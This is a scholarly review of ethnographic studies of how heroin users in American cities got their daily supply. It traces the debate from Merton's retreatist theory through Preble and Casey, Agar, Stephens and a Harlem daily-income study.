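# Ethnographic accounts of how heroin users obtain their daily supply

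## Heroin dependence, street ethnography and the image of the idle addict

Ethnographers of heroin use spend long periods with dependent users in the places where they live, buy and inject. Since the 1960s these researchers, many of them in American cities, have recorded how users get the drug each day: where the money comes from, who sells, who shares, and what happens when a day goes badly. Their accounts contradicted an older picture of the addict as withdrawn and idle.

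A few street terms recur in this literature. A *hustle* is any regular way, legal or not, of getting money or drugs for the day. *Copping* means finding a seller and buying the drug, for oneself or for someone else, and a *copping area* is a place where buyers know they will find sellers. A *habit* is the amount of heroin a dependent user needs each day to avoid withdrawal, the illness that begins some hours after the last dose. Users in withdrawal say they are *sick* or *dopesick*.

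### Why a user must buy again within the day

Heroin is morphine with two acetyl groups attached, and the body quickly turns it back into morphine. *The Destructive Capacity of Drug Abuse*, a medical overview, traces heroin's pleasure to the brain's reward pathway. Certain neurons there release dopamine, a chemical signal involved in reward, and neighbouring cells normally inhibit them. Heroin suppresses these neighbouring cells, so the neurons release more dopamine.

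Tolerance is the need for more of a drug to get the same effect. According to the overview, part of it arises in the locus coeruleus, a cluster of neurons involved in attention and arousal. A first dose of heroin slows these neurons. With continued use they return to their normal rate despite the drug, and only a larger dose will slow them again. The same adjustment causes much of withdrawal. It persists after the drug wears off, so the arousal system becomes overactive, and the user sweats, shivers, cramps, vomits and cannot sleep.

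How long a dose lasts depends on the person, the purity and the size of the habit. *The Evolution of Illicit-Drug Detection*, a review of testing methods rather than a clinical study, gives about 8 to 12 hours. This is best treated as an upper limit, since the pleasurable effects fade much sooner. Users' own reports fit this range. In *Drug preparation, injection, and sharing practices in Tajikistan*, participants from two towns said people usually injected two or three times a day, and once or twice when heroin was scarce. Many said that when it was plentiful, most people injected five or six times a day and finished their supply within a day or two. They used the extra heroin in bigger and more frequent doses instead of saving it, and soon had to look for more.

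Users interviewed for *Changes in the development of opioid tolerance on re-exposure* described how taking more heroin raised their tolerance, which meant they needed still more, at shorter intervals. A few tried to limit their intake, one because the habit was already hard enough to fund.

New users may know none of this until they first run out. Clausen (1957), in *Social and Psychological Factors in Narcotics Addiction*, followed the sociologist Alfred Lindesmith in treating the first withdrawal as the turning point. The user runs short, or stops to prove they can, then falls ill and discovers that another dose ends the illness. From then on, the user takes heroin to prevent withdrawal as well as for pleasure, and has to plan a future supply by getting to know other users and learning how they buy.

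The daily search for heroin that ethnographers described results from the combination of a short-acting drug and an illegal, expensive market. Clausen noted that before the Harrison Act of 1914, the federal law that restricted narcotics, addicted Americans could get their drugs legally at very low cost. Afterwards, anyone who kept up an addiction had to break the law.

### The theory of retreat

Sociologists included addicts in their theories well before they had many descriptions of how addicts lived. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) wanted to explain why some social structures push people towards breaking rules. Anomie, a term associated with the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, is a state in which the rules of conduct have lost their influence. Merton distinguished the goals a culture teaches people to want, which in America meant above all wealth, from the means it approves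 for reaching them. People can accept or reject either, and he set out five possible responses.

| Response | Cultural goals | Approved means |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | accepts | accepts |
| Innovation | accepts | rejects |
| Ritualism | rejects | accepts |
| Retreatism | rejects | rejects |
| Rebellion | replaces with new ones | replaces with new ones |

Merton classed drug addicts as retreatists, along with psychotics, outcasts, tramps and chronic drunkards, all of whom he described as "in the society but not of it". On his account, the future retreatist has thoroughly absorbed both the culture's goal of success and its belief that only approved methods are right. He fails because the approved methods that work are not open to someone in his position. A person with a weaker conscience would turn to fraud or theft, which Merton called innovation, but the retreatist has internalized the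 prohibition against them. He ends the conflict by giving up both the goal and the means. Merton described the result as "defeatism, quietism and resignation".

Merton qualified his use of the retreatist label. He explained that the categories describe how people act in particular situations, not their whole personalities. In a footnote he also conceded that his list was a shorthand. Insofar as the people on it hold to the values of their own group, or partly to those of conventional society, their conduct is not retreatist. By that test, an addict with a reputation to keep up among other addicts would fall outside the category, but Merton offered no observations to show whether many addicts were like that. The core of the passage is almost unchanged in his 1968 edition, excerpted on a Rogers State University page.

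Richard Cloward, whom Merton had mentored, and Lloyd Ohlin applied the idea to street gangs. In *Delinquency and Opportunity* (1960), they asked why delinquent rules of conduct develop, and why some groups' rules prescribe theft and others' prescribe violence or drug use. Part of their answer, as summarised in *Structural Strain*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, was that access to illegitimate opportunities is unequal too. A boy who wants to live by stealing needs people to teach him and somebody to buy the goods, and many neighbourhoods offer neither. He may then join a gang that fights for status. In the usual textbook version, given in Simply Psychology's *Subcultural Theories of Deviance*, those who get into neither kind of group are "double failures", who have succeeded neither lawfully nor in crime, and they withdraw into drink or drugs.

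Cloward and Ohlin thus changed the reason for the retreat. Merton's addict was too scrupulous to steal, whereas theirs might have been willing but lacked the opportunity or the talent. In both accounts, drug use begins after the person has stopped trying, and neither leads one to expect an addict who is enterprising in pursuing heroin.

The theory covered only a small part of the population that used heroin, and its evidence was thin. *Cloward and Ohlin's Strain Theory Reexamined* describes the theory's subject as gangs among urban lower-class boys. Harvey Feldman and Michael Aldrich reviewed the theory's sources in a chapter of *The Collection and Interpretation of Data from Hidden Populations*, edited by Lambert (1990). They found that the picture of a retreatist subculture rested on a single descriptive study, Harold Finestone's "Cats, Kicks, and Color" (1957), about black heroin addicts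 in Chicago. Finestone interviewed his subjects in an office and took their slang and their liking for cool jazz as marks of the addict, when both were common among black people on the street whether or not they used heroin. Feldman and Aldrich thought the idea lasted despite this partly because Cloward and Ohlin's book became the basis of Mobilization for Youth, a New York delinquency project that served as a trial run for the antipoverty programme of the 1960s.

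Psychiatrists and psychologists had reached a similar view of addicts by a different route. Fontaine and Pooley (2020), in *Addiction*, describe how federal institutions generally promoted research that located addiction in personal psychology or in the drug's action on the brain, while Lindesmith and a few other sociologists maintained a marginal alternative. The psychological view was still current in 1980, when the psychiatrist David Ausubel wrote in *Theories on Drug Abuse* (edited by Lettieri, Sayers and Pearson, 1980) that most chronic addicts were motivationally immature people who lacked self-reliance, initiative and long-range goals.

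### Early objections

Lindesmith and John Gagnon answered the sociological version in "Anomie and drug addiction", a chapter in Clinard's *Anomie and deviant behavior* (1964), which also included a chapter by Merton. They argued that the theory had the order of events wrong, since an addict's poverty and distance from ordinary ambitions may result from dependence on an outlawed drug rather than cause it. They also looked at who became addicted under different laws and in different occupations, and found many addicts who had not been shut out of success.

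Some material in Clausen's earlier review supports them. Early patients at the federal narcotics hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, had about the same schooling as the general population, except for a surplus of graduates of professional schools. Clausen attributed the surplus to physicians, nurses, pharmacists and dentists, who had easy access to narcotics. Practising physicians are hard to describe as double failures. But the review also contains evidence for the other side. By the 1950s, three-quarters of the adolescent users whom researchers had identified in New York lived in fifteen per cent of the city's census tracts, the poorest and most crowded ones. Blocked opportunity may well have influenced who started using, but it does not follow that users were idle afterwards.

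Clausen quotes a study by the staff of the Chicago Area Project, a delinquency prevention programme, on the "frantic junkie", a newly dependent user without a steady source. This person steals constantly, is often arrested, and never knows whether the next shot will come before withdrawal sickness starts. The staff thought that nobody could stand this for long. The user either tried to quit or moved to more controlled opiate use, paid for by better-planned crime.

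Arrest records provide similar evidence. In *Narcotics and Criminality* (1957), Finestone compared the serious offences for which Chicago police arrested known narcotics users in 1951 with the police department's overall figures. Theft, excluding car theft, made up 58.8 per cent of the users' arrests and 31.0 per cent of arrests overall, while robbery made up 16.2 and 7.3 per cent, and assault 1.3 and 19.7 per cent. These figures fit poorly with quietism, but they don't refute the double-failure thesis, since a defender could argue that competent thieves don't get caught. Finestone's 1952 interviews with young addicts also fit poorly with quietism, because he found that adult "junkies" had a certain prestige in some of the circles where these youths looked for recognition.

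### What street ethnography is

Much of the older picture of the addict came from institutions. Clausen observed that research on the addict's personality had been done almost entirely on confined patients and people in psychoanalysis. He distrusted the diagnoses because the examiner knew which subjects were addicts and usually expected to find something wrong with them. Confinement also made it hard to judge whether addicts were idle, since a patient at Lexington had no heroin to look for and would have seemed inactive whatever he did outside.

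Street ethnographers study drug users by observing and talking with them over long periods in the places where they live and buy drugs. Feldman and Aldrich describe the aim as an insider's view of a group, and the basic procedure as going where its members go, watching what happens, and then asking about it. In another chapter of Lambert's collection, Wayne Wiebel, who worked among Chicago drug users for years, explains how he did this. He spent time in copping areas, pool halls, bars, parks and shooting galleries (places where users gather to inject). If he could, he got a trusted acquaintance to introduce him; otherwise he found an ordinary reason to be there, such as a game of pool or a meal. He first worked out who held which position in the group, then sought out the people with high standing, since their approval gave him access to the others. Projects of this kind also hired people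 from the local drug scene, rented storefronts as field stations, and paid for interviews.

Street ethnography is good at showing the sequence of a user's day, including what he does on waking, whom he sees next and what he tries when his first plan fails. It also shows skill, because an observer can watch someone judge a seller or talk a price down, which a questionnaire is unlikely to cover. And it can show what an activity means to the people doing it. Several ethnographers of the 1960s, among them Edward Preble and John Casey in New York, concluded that taking heroin and risking arrest could raise a person's standing in neighbourhoods that valued daring.

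Ethnographers can also notice things that large surveys miss. In the 1970s, ethnographers in four cities traced the arrival of PCP, an anaesthetic young people had begun taking for its effects, to 1973. They found that its use rose clearly in 1974 and levelled off in 1975. Feldman and Aldrich report that when the researchers checked national survey data for those years, they found no mention of the drug.

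Fieldwork cannot establish how common a pattern is, because nobody has a list of all heroin users from which to draw a random sample. An ethnographer who finds that twenty people hustle from morning to night has not learned what share of the city's users do the same. The findings also describe only one place and time, and a change in price, policing or purity can make them outdated.

The way researchers find people also tends to favour the picture of users as active. Someone who waits in a copping area meets users who are up, outdoors and looking for heroin. Users who stay in a room while a partner or relative brings the drug are much harder to meet. A preference for high-status contacts probably adds to the bias, since a person who cannot keep himself supplied is unlikely to have much status. Even the interview fee is a small source of money for the day. These problems do not invalidate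 what an ethnographer has watched somebody do, but they are a reason for caution when generalising from the users in an account to users in general.

The addict has become the standard example of a hijacked reward system, in which an agent gets the reward directly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect a machine in that condition to stop acting on the world. The comparison raises the question of whether addicts are in fact idle.

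## New York in the 1960s: Preble and Casey

Edward Preble and John Casey published "Taking Care of Business: The Heroin User's Life on the Street" in the *International Journal of the Addictions* in 1969. The title came from a phrase that New York heroin users gave in answer to a greeting, meaning that they were busy. Preble and Casey argued that heroin users in the city's poor neighbourhoods worked at getting the drug much as other people work at a demanding job. This argument directly challenged retreatism and is the starting point for most later field studies of heroin users.

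### Preble's route into the field

Preble (1922–1982) was an anthropologist whose first degree was in economics. Bruce Johnson, his research partner for seven years, wrote a tribute to him for the final report of their last project together, *The Economic Behavior of Street Opiate Users* (Johnson, Goldstein and colleagues, 1983). Preble studied anthropology at Columbia University and psychotherapy at the New York School of Psychiatry, where he later taught. As a graduate student with a wife and five children, he took what jobs he could find, including one as a tennis professional. In the late 1950s he ran an after-school centre at a junior high school on Manhattan's Upper East Side, where much of his work was keeping rival street gangs from fighting.

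In the autumn of 1957, Preble came back from his summer holiday to find the gang members quiet, peaceful and sleepy. He thought his work had calmed them, until he found out that they had started using heroin. The story is awkward for "Taking Care of Business" because the boys looked very much like the withdrawn addict of the older theory. But they were new users, and by Preble and Casey's account heroin was easier to afford in 1957 than a few years later.

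Preble kept in touch with these youths for the next 25 years. Some became safecrackers, fences (dealers in stolen goods) or loan sharks, and others found ordinary jobs. Many became addicted. He gave them room and board when they were out of work, spoke for them in court and telephoned them in prison. He was godfather to many of their children, and people on the street called him "Doc". According to Johnson, he was the only outsider regularly invited to the annual dinner of former inmates of Sing Sing prison.

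These friendships gave him access that few researchers have had. Someone who sees the same people at weddings and funerals can check what they tell him against what he already knows, and they have less reason to perform for him. But because he was sociable and liked street life, his friends may have been livelier and better connected than most users, and his affection for them could have biased how he interpreted their lives.

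### Four neighbourhoods and a hospital

Preble and Casey interviewed patients at the Drug Addiction Unit of Manhattan State Hospital, a public psychiatric hospital. They also observed and interviewed people, singly and in groups, in four poor neighbourhoods: East Harlem, the Lower East Side and Yorkville in Manhattan, and Claremont in the Bronx. About 85 per cent of the hospital's addict patients came from these neighbourhoods.

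Preble worked at the Upper East Side centre, near Yorkville and East Harlem, from 1955 to 1969. He also directed a street centre on the Lower East Side from 1963 to 1967, and joined the research staff of Manhattan State Hospital in 1968. Johnson traces Preble and Casey's paper to Preble's first federal research grant, which funded a study of street gangs and drug use from 1962 to 1964. The paper so draws more on years of acquaintance than on a single season of fieldwork.

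With both groups to draw on, Preble and Casey could check the patients' stories against what they saw users do on the street.

The 85 per cent figure is the share of one hospital's addict patients who lived in the four neighbourhoods, not the share of New York's heroin users covered by the study. Hospital patients were also an unusual group. In 1958 the city had about 20,000 addicts, roughly a third of the estimated national total, but Gotham Center's *Greenwich Village Fights the Heroin Epidemic, 1958–1963* notes that no city hospital would admit an adult for addiction alone. Wiebel, in Lambert's collection, treats admissions to treatment as a useful first guide to where a kind of drug user can be found, but only an indirect reflection of how people use drugs. Preble and Casey used them in roughly that way. The hospital's records could show that they were working in the right neighbourhoods,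 but not how typical the people they met there were.

### How heroin became expensive and weak

Preble and Casey begin by arguing that the pace and direction of change in New York's heroin use matched those of wider social changes. In their account, users between the world wars came mainly from entertainment and crime. After 1945 heroin spread among young people in poor neighbourhoods, and at first it was cheap and fairly strong. The historian Eric Schneider gives a similar outline in The Garden Island's *Opioid epidemic shares chilling similarities with the past* (2017), saying that after the war heroin in the north-east was used mainly by black people and Puerto Ricans. By the late 1960s young white people in the East Village, which borders the Lower East Side, were also taking it up. Preble and Casey excluded this newer group and wrote about lower-class users, most of whom belonged to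 ethnic minorities.

Preble and Casey treat a severe shortage in 1961, which users called a panic, as the turning point. When supplies returned, the heroin was more diluted and more expensive. Users who had once got by on small sums now had to find money all the time.

To explain the poor quality, Preble and Casey followed the drug down a chain of sellers. An importer brought in heroin by the kilogram and sold it to a "kilo connection". The "connection", the "weight dealer" and the "street dealer" came below him. The last seller was the "juggler", who dealt in small amounts, was usually a user himself and sold mainly to pay for his own habit. Sellers along the chain added cheap powder to the heroin, usually milk sugar or quinine. If four sellers in a row each double the weight by adding powder, heroin that began at 80 per cent purity ends at 5 per cent.

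Policing explains much of the chain's length. A New York police chief named McCahey explained around 1970 that big dealers avoided street sales because they carried the greatest risk of arrest. They also avoided the "factories" where workers diluted the drug. A large dealer could buy a kilogram for $5,000 to $6,000, sell it for $11,000 to $14,000, and have nothing more to do with it. Everyone below him took a risk and added to the price.

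Consumers Union, the American consumer organisation, calculated that little of heroin's street price went to the farmer. With Turkish opium at $25 a kilogram on the black market, the opium needed for a $5 New York bag cost about a quarter of a cent. Since it takes roughly ten kilograms of opium to make one of heroin, a bag would have held about 10 milligrams of the drug. A kilogram of pure heroin would therefore fill about 100,000 bags, which would sell for half a million dollars. The calculation is rough, and much of the money was not profit, because many small sellers injected part of what they bought. Still, most of the rise in price clearly came after the large dealers had sold.

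### The work of getting heroin

According to Preble and Casey, the high cost and poor quality of heroin together forced the street user into a full-time economic career. A user who needed three $5 bags a day, which was not a large habit, would have spent $105 a week on heroin alone. The federal minimum wage was then $1.60 an hour, so a 40-hour week paid $64 before tax. A user with a poorly paid job would have had to find more money elsewhere, and he might well have had trouble keeping the job once withdrawal began to interrupt his day.

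A user who steals to raise $105 has to take goods worth much more than that, because a stolen coat, for example, sells on the street for less than the shop price. He then has to find a buyer for the goods, a seller with decent heroin, and a safe place to inject. If a seller cheats him, he has to get his money back or start again. He has to do all of this without being arrested.

Preble and Casey described several typical careers. Some users specialised in burglary or shoplifting. Others, known on the street as "flat-footed hustlers", would commit almost any crime for money given the chance. Jugglers and other small dealers earned their heroin through the drug trade, and much of a user's life on the street was organised around buying and selling the drug. Neighbours took part in this economy by buying stolen goods cheaply. People still wanted these bargains when Preble's later project opened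 a storefront office in East Harlem. Johnson and colleagues recall that after a seller of stolen goods left, a local field worker would claim to have an errand and head the same way, apparently to buy something.

Users who live like this are seldom still, and Preble and Casey thought one could recognize them in a poor neighbourhood by their quick, purposeful walk. By their account, the high after each injection takes up only a small part of the day, and users spend the rest on work that requires alertness and resourcefulness.

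The economic argument can also be tested, because if heroin use is a kind of career, people should be more likely to take it up when other careers are closed to them. Helmer and Vietorisz, in *Drug use, the labour market and class conflict*, drew this conclusion from "Taking Care of Business" and several other studies of the heroin trade, and predicted that the number of people entering the trade and the community of buyers would rise and fall sharply with conditions in the labour market. Cloward and Ohlin could have accepted much of that, since they too traced drug use to blocked opportunity, but they differed from Preble and Casey over what the user did next.

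### The thesis about meaning

Preble and Casey concluded that heroin gave lower-class users, most of them from minority groups, "a motivation and rationale" for pursuing a meaningful, though deviant, life, rather than a euphoric escape from the psychological and social problems of ghetto life. They argued that these users were addicted less to heroin than to the whole career of a heroin user, and compared them to the driven business executive who says he works for money but really lives for the challenge.

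"Taking Care of Business" makes claims about what heroin users do and why they do it, and the evidence for the first is much better. Preble could spend years watching people steal, sell, bargain and hurry about the neighbourhood. He and Casey could not directly observe what this activity meant to users, so they had to infer it from what users said and how they seemed to feel about their days.

The argument that users are not seeking euphoric escape rests partly on the weakness of the heroin, which gives a tolerant user little pleasure. Pleasure alone therefore seems a poor explanation for how hard users work to get the drug. But a user who can no longer get high may still be working to avoid withdrawal, which is enough to keep him on the street from morning to night. He might hate every hour of it, like the "frantic junkie" of the Chicago Area Project.

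The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when heroin, or a substitute for it, is easy to get. Users who are mainly avoiding withdrawal should stop hustling and feel relieved, while users who live for the career should miss it. The legal buyers of the years before 1914 and the addicted physicians at Lexington suggest that people can stay addicted to opiates without any street career. This does not refute Preble and Casey, who wrote only about poor New Yorkers in the 1960s and argued that these users had few of the other sources of purpose that a physician has.

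Methadone treatment came closer to testing the thesis on the same kind of people. Methadone is a long-acting opioid that clinics give to heroin users to prevent withdrawal, and patients who take it have much less need to hustle. In 1977 Preble and Thomas Miller published a controversial paper called "Methadone, Wine, and Welfare". Preble believed that many heroin users became alcoholics after they entered methadone treatment, and he linked the drinking to "boosting", the use of alcohol to strengthen methadone's effect. Johnson thought that the patients had simply continued drinking problems they already had, though in 1983 he regarded the question as unresolved. Either explanation could account for the drinking even if the patients did not miss their old careers, so the drinking is weak evidence that they did.

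Johnson's summary of the 1969 paper is more cautious than the original. He wrote that Preble had shown that users pursued a way of life which they *felt* was positive and meaningful, given their situation. Interviews and long acquaintance can support that claim, but they are weaker evidence that the career mattered more to users than the drug did. According to Johnson, Preble preferred strong statements to qualified ones because people reacted to them. Johnson said later research had shown that Preble was on target in "Methadone, Wine, and Welfare", "even if not precisely correct". The same could fairly be said of the conclusion of "Taking Care of Business".

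### Later judgements

The paper became a standard reference. Johnson thought it had profoundly changed how professionals saw heroin users, and he and his colleagues also used the title *Taking Care of Business* for the 1985 book based on their later Harlem study. Walters used it again in *"Taking Care of Business" Updated*, an account of users' daily routines. *Review of E. Preble and J. J. Casey, "Taking care of business"*, by the University of South Florida criminologist Richard Dembo (1997), appeared 28 years after Preble and Casey's paper in the same journal, by then renamed *Substance Use & Misuse*. Dembo placed the paper in a literature that runs from psychiatrists who sorted addicts into personality types, such as Lawrence Kolb in 1925, to the street research of the 1970s and after.

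Critics have since accused such accounts of romanticising a hard life. Another objection is that Preble and Casey left out women. *Taking Care of Business in a Male-Dominated Drug Economy* (2022), a study of women who use drugs, makes this point, though it also calls the 1969 paper seminal and credits it with replacing the image of the user as a weak, apathetic victim with that of a resourceful person who makes active decisions. Drug research had mostly been done by men and about men, and it continued to portray women as passive and powerless long after male users had come to be seen as enterprising.

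## What a hustler has to know: Agar's study and the street addict role

Preble and Casey described what heroin users did on the streets of New York. An observer can see a user walk past one seller and stop at another, but not why. The anthropologist Michael Agar tried to record the reasons for such choices. In *Ripping and running*, Agar (1973) treated addicts as experts in a difficult way of life and asked what someone would have to know to live it. The title is a street phrase for an addict's hurried days.

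### Bringing the street into a hospital

Agar worked with patients in the federal hospital at Lexington, where he could not watch anyone buy heroin. Instead, he talked with them, learned their vocabulary, and had them act out situations from their lives outside. He then based further questions on these scenes. A person who acts out a purchase has to go through it in order, so he is more likely to include details that he would leave out of a story as too obvious to mention.

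"Formal" in the book's subtitle, *A Formal Ethnography of Urban Heroin Addicts*, refers to an approach that some anthropologists borrowed from linguistics. A grammarian writes down rules that speakers follow but can't state, and a formal ethnographer tries to do the same for what members of a group know how to do.

Agar modelled the addict's day as a chain of events, each producing what the next one needs. Hustling brings in cash, copping exchanges the cash for heroin, and injecting the heroin gives the addict some hours without withdrawal. Each event has its own requirements and can go wrong in its own ways.

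| Event | What the user needs | What he gets | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting money | An opportunity, a skill, and enough health to use it | Cash | Nothing to steal or sell, no buyer, arrest |
| Copping | Cash and a seller | Heroin | No seller, fake or weak heroin, robbery, arrest |
| Injecting | Heroin, a syringe and a safe place | Relief from withdrawal | Missing equipment, interruption, too little heroin |

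The chain then starts again, though a user can sometimes skip a step. Someone who takes his pay in heroin does not have to find a seller, and someone with money left from yesterday can go straight out to buy.

### One purchase, step by step

An invented case shows how the choices depend on one another. A user in New York in the late 1960s has $7, and a bag of heroin costs $5. He last injected seven hours ago and expects to be sick soon.

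He has to decide whether to buy now or raise more money first. If he buys now, he will feel well but will have only $2 when he next needs heroin. If he steals first, he may be able to buy enough for the whole day, but he may fall ill before he has sold anything, and a shoplifter who is sweating and cramping attracts attention. The choice depends on how long he can stay well and how quickly his usual hustle pays. With perhaps an hour before he falls ill and no quick source of cash, he decides to buy.

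Next he needs a seller. The one he knows has reason to treat a daily customer fairly, but may be out of stock or in jail. A stranger may be easier to find, but he may be selling milk sugar, or he may take the $5 and not return, which users call a *burn*. A buyer's past behavior also matters. In the 1960s, the sociologist Herbert Blumer and his staff knew a young dealer in Oakland, California, who would burn anybody he felt had crossed him.

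The buyer cannot measure how strong a bag is. Heroin tastes bitter, but so does the quinine in many bags, so he learns little by tasting it. He can ask people who bought from the same seller that morning, although a friend of the seller may lie. Suppose he learns that the familiar seller's bags reliably contain 6 milligrams of heroin, while two out of three of the stranger's bags contain 10 milligrams and the rest contain none. On average the stranger's bag is the better buy, at about 6.7 milligrams. But if the user needs 5 milligrams to stop being sick, the familiar seller's bag is certain to be enough, while the stranger's leaves him sick and without money one time in three. If he had $50 and no sickness coming on, he could risk buying from the stranger.

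The police affect where and from whom a user buys heroin, and where he injects it. A busy copping area offers more sellers and more people to ask about quality, but officers know about it too. A stranger who is unusually keen to sell or buy may be an undercover officer. Once the user has the bag, he is carrying evidence, so he wants to inject somewhere close by.

The last decision, where to inject, is easy if he has a room nearby with a syringe in it. Otherwise he might use a hallway or a roof, which is free but leaves him open to interruption. A shooting gallery gives him shelter and perhaps a syringe, in return for a small payment or some of his heroin. The $2 he kept back is useful here, because giving up part of a 6-milligram bag could leave him with less than the 5 milligrams he needs.

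The consequences of a failure depend on where in the chain it happens. If the seller is missing, the user loses time but still has his money. If the bag is fake, he has to start hustling again, now sicker and with $2, and he may take a risk he would have refused an hour earlier. If he is arrested, the chain ends and he begins withdrawal in a cell. Even if every step succeeds, he has to start again, with perhaps another eight hours to find the money for the next bag.

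### How far to trust the patients

A man in a hospital can describe the purchase he wishes he had made. Nobody there can check his story, and other patients may admire him for it. He has less reason to mention the days when a girlfriend brought the heroin or when he lay in bed sick. Some patients were in Lexington under court order and may have been careful about what they told anyone connected with the institution.

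The Oakland project shows how badly early interviews can mislead. *The World of Youthful Drug Use* (Blumer, Sutter and colleagues, 1967) describes eighteen months of work with young drug users, whom the staff originally hoped to persuade to stop. Many newcomers suspected the staff of working secretly for the police. Others quietly deceived them, as they would any conventional outsider. After comparing recordings of the same person discussing the same topics nine months to a year apart, the staff concluded that the information from the first six months would have given them a very distorted picture. Most of these young people used marijuana and amphetamines rather than heroin, but heroin users had at least as much to hide.

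Patients' exaggeration weakens some of Agar's findings more than others. A patient who boasts about outwitting sellers still has to describe a purchase that other addicts would recognise. If many patients name the same steps and the same dangers, their agreement is good evidence of what users know, but not of how often any one of them chose well.

For an earlier study, *Opium Addiction in Chicago* (1937), Bingham Dai took detailed life histories and interpreted them with the help of psychoanalysis. He found "infantile" personalities who depended too much on others and tended to withdraw from responsibility. Feldman and Aldrich, in Lambert's collection, suggest that Dai saw so much pathology because he drew many of his cases from the city's Psychopathic Hospital. Yet Agar also worked in a hospital, and he described people who planned and weighed risks. The two findings are compatible, since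 a person can depend heavily on others and still be a shrewd buyer of heroin. They probably differ largely because Dai asked what had gone wrong in his patients' lives, while Agar wanted to learn how to do what his patients did.

Even an accurate account of the chain would not show how busy users were. Two patients might describe hustling identically although one did it for ten hours a day and the other for one, and a man might know how to burgle a flat but live on his mother's money. Still, the model makes total idleness look unlikely for a user who has to supply himself, since every dose requires several successful steps.

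### When skill brings respect

Feldman and Aldrich write that from the 1940s to the 1960s, ethnographers turned from asking why people used drugs to asking how they became and stayed involved with them. Many borrowed the idea of a career from Everett Hughes, who studied occupations. Howard Becker applied it to rule-breaking in general and to drug users in particular. Several researchers found that heroin users, like people in other careers, had skills to learn and a reputation to gain or lose.

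Finestone's "Cats, Kicks, and Color", the study that Cloward and Ohlin relied on for their retreatist subculture, already contains much of this idea. His "cat" was a young heroin user who wanted to appear cool. He looked down on ordinary jobs and lived by his hustle, preferring charm and persuasion to force. He sought the "kick", an intense experience that conventional people disapproved of, and heroin was the greatest kick. A cat had to hustle well to keep up this life, and his self-respect depended on doing it with style, though a theorist interested in lawful work could describe him as having withdrawn from society. Finestone's office interviews are good evidence of what his subjects admired, but much weaker evidence of how well they lived up to it.

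Alan Sutter, who worked among black drug users in Oakland, published "The World of the Righteous Dope Fiend" in 1966. The righteous, or genuine, dope fiend was committed to heroin and took pride in supporting a real habit by his own efforts. Among people who share this standard, a large habit, which a doctor would see as a loss of control, can be a mark of ability because it takes more money to maintain.

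Feldman offered a related explanation in "Ideological Supports to Becoming and Remaining a Heroin Addict" (1968). Where young men admired daring, heroin's frightening reputation made trying it another way to prove themselves. *Heroin Addiction in the 1950s*, which cites Finestone, Sutter, and Preble and Casey, likewise describes a change in how young men in the ghettos proved their manhood, from street fighting to a "cool pose" based on knowing about drugs. This fits the sleepy, peaceful gang members Preble found in 1957. But a wish to look brave explains why someone first injects heroin better than why he continues once it has become routine and many of his friends take it too.

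The respect also depended on who was judging. A righteous dope fiend might have high standing among other addicts but none among young marijuana smokers in the same city at about the same time. The young people in the Oakland report, which Sutter helped to write, mostly despised heroin users. When former addicts came to talk to them, they listened with interest but thought of them as "relics" of an old style of drug use. They considered excessive users of any drug weak-minded. They did value skill, and answered warnings about arrest by taking better precautions, but they did not think a talent for keeping up a heroin habit was anything to be proud of.

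Blumer and colleagues looked for influential people who knew a great deal about drugs and moved in many circles, so their main informants unsurprisingly seem capable. Even these people often failed. Richard, a 21-year-old former heroin addict, could manipulate officials, including his probation officer, and could usually look after himself, but he still got into knife fights or carried concealed weapons and had been locked up several times. Albert, one of the most valuable informants, had once belonged to a citywide burglary ring and died when somebody shot him during an evening of heavy drinking.

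### The street addict role

In *Street Addict Role* (1991), Richard Stephens, a sociologist at Cleveland State University, combined this research into a general theory of heroin addiction. He drew on role theory, which explains behavior by what people expect of someone in a given position, and on symbolic interactionism, the view that people come to understand themselves partly through how others respond to them.

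Stephens argues that heroin users on the street form a subculture whose main role is the street addict. For many of them the role becomes "a blueprint for living", and they commit heavily to it and organise their behaviour and sense of who they are around it. On this theory, a new user learns from others what a good street addict does, including how to hustle and whom to cheat. As he gets better at it, other users notice, and their respect gives him a reason to continue. Meanwhile he may lose touch with people who knew him as a worker or a son. If he stops using heroin, he loses most of his friends and the one thing he is known for being good at.

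Stephens used the theory to explain how people become addicts, why they remain so and how they may eventually stop. He offered it as an alternative to explanations based on a defective personality or mainly on the drug's effects. It would explain why a patient who leaves hospital free of withdrawal soon returns to the street, since treatment has ended his physical need but he still has the same friends and the same idea of himself. Harvey Siegal, a medical school professor whose praise the publisher quotes, thought the theory explained why "junkie behavior" was so difficult to extinguish in patients, and said it made intuitive sense to people who had worked with them. Their agreement is a reason to take the theory seriously, but clinicians mostly meet the users who come back and see much less of those who drop the role without help.

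Outreach workers' experience during the AIDS epidemic gives the theory some indirect support. If users defend their role above all, they should readily change habits that have little to do with it. Feldman and Aldrich report that injectors in San Francisco, Chicago and other cities changed how they shared and cleaned needles fairly quickly. They concluded that addicts will change as long as they can keep the customs and values essential to their identity. However, cleaning a needle costs almost nothing and does not reduce a user's supply of heroin, so someone who cared only about avoiding withdrawal and infection would have done the same.

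The theory also risks being circular. If a researcher infers a man's commitment to the street addict role from the fact that he hustles all day, that commitment cannot then explain the hustling. To test the theory, a researcher would need to ask users how strongly they identified with the role and separately record how they spent their days. If role commitment matters, more committed users should hustle more than less committed users with equally large habits and equally little money.

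## Harlem, 1978 to 1982: a daily account of income and drugs

To explain why some users hustle more than others, a researcher needs to know what they do each day. In the mid-1970s nobody had good figures on this. Most published estimates of how much heroin people used, and how they paid for it, came from people in treatment or jail recalling their lives outside. From 1978 to 1982, Bruce Johnson, Paul Goldstein, Edward Preble and others asked active users in Harlem what they had earned, spent and taken over the past few days.

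When Johnson and Preble applied for federal money in 1977, the reviewers doubted that active users would reveal so much. Johnson discussed the problem with Michael Agar, who suggested that the reviewers would pay for eighteen months of trials. The trials lasted two years, and the main study ran from 1980 until May 1982.

### How the interviews worked

Johnson and colleagues opened research storefronts in East Harlem and Central Harlem and hired former heroin users to recruit participants. Participants came in on five consecutive days and each time described the day before. They then came in once a week for four weeks and described each of the past seven days, for a total of 33 days. The project paid them about $10 an interview. About a third returned months later for more weekly interviews.

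Of the 238 people who started, 201 completed at least 33 days. Together they described 11,417 days, or about 57 each. Three-quarters were men, and almost all were black or Hispanic. Half had first used heroin ten or more years earlier.

Interviewers asked people about their cash from every source, what they spent it on, and which drugs they had used and bought. They also asked what people had received without paying, a question earlier researchers had rarely asked.

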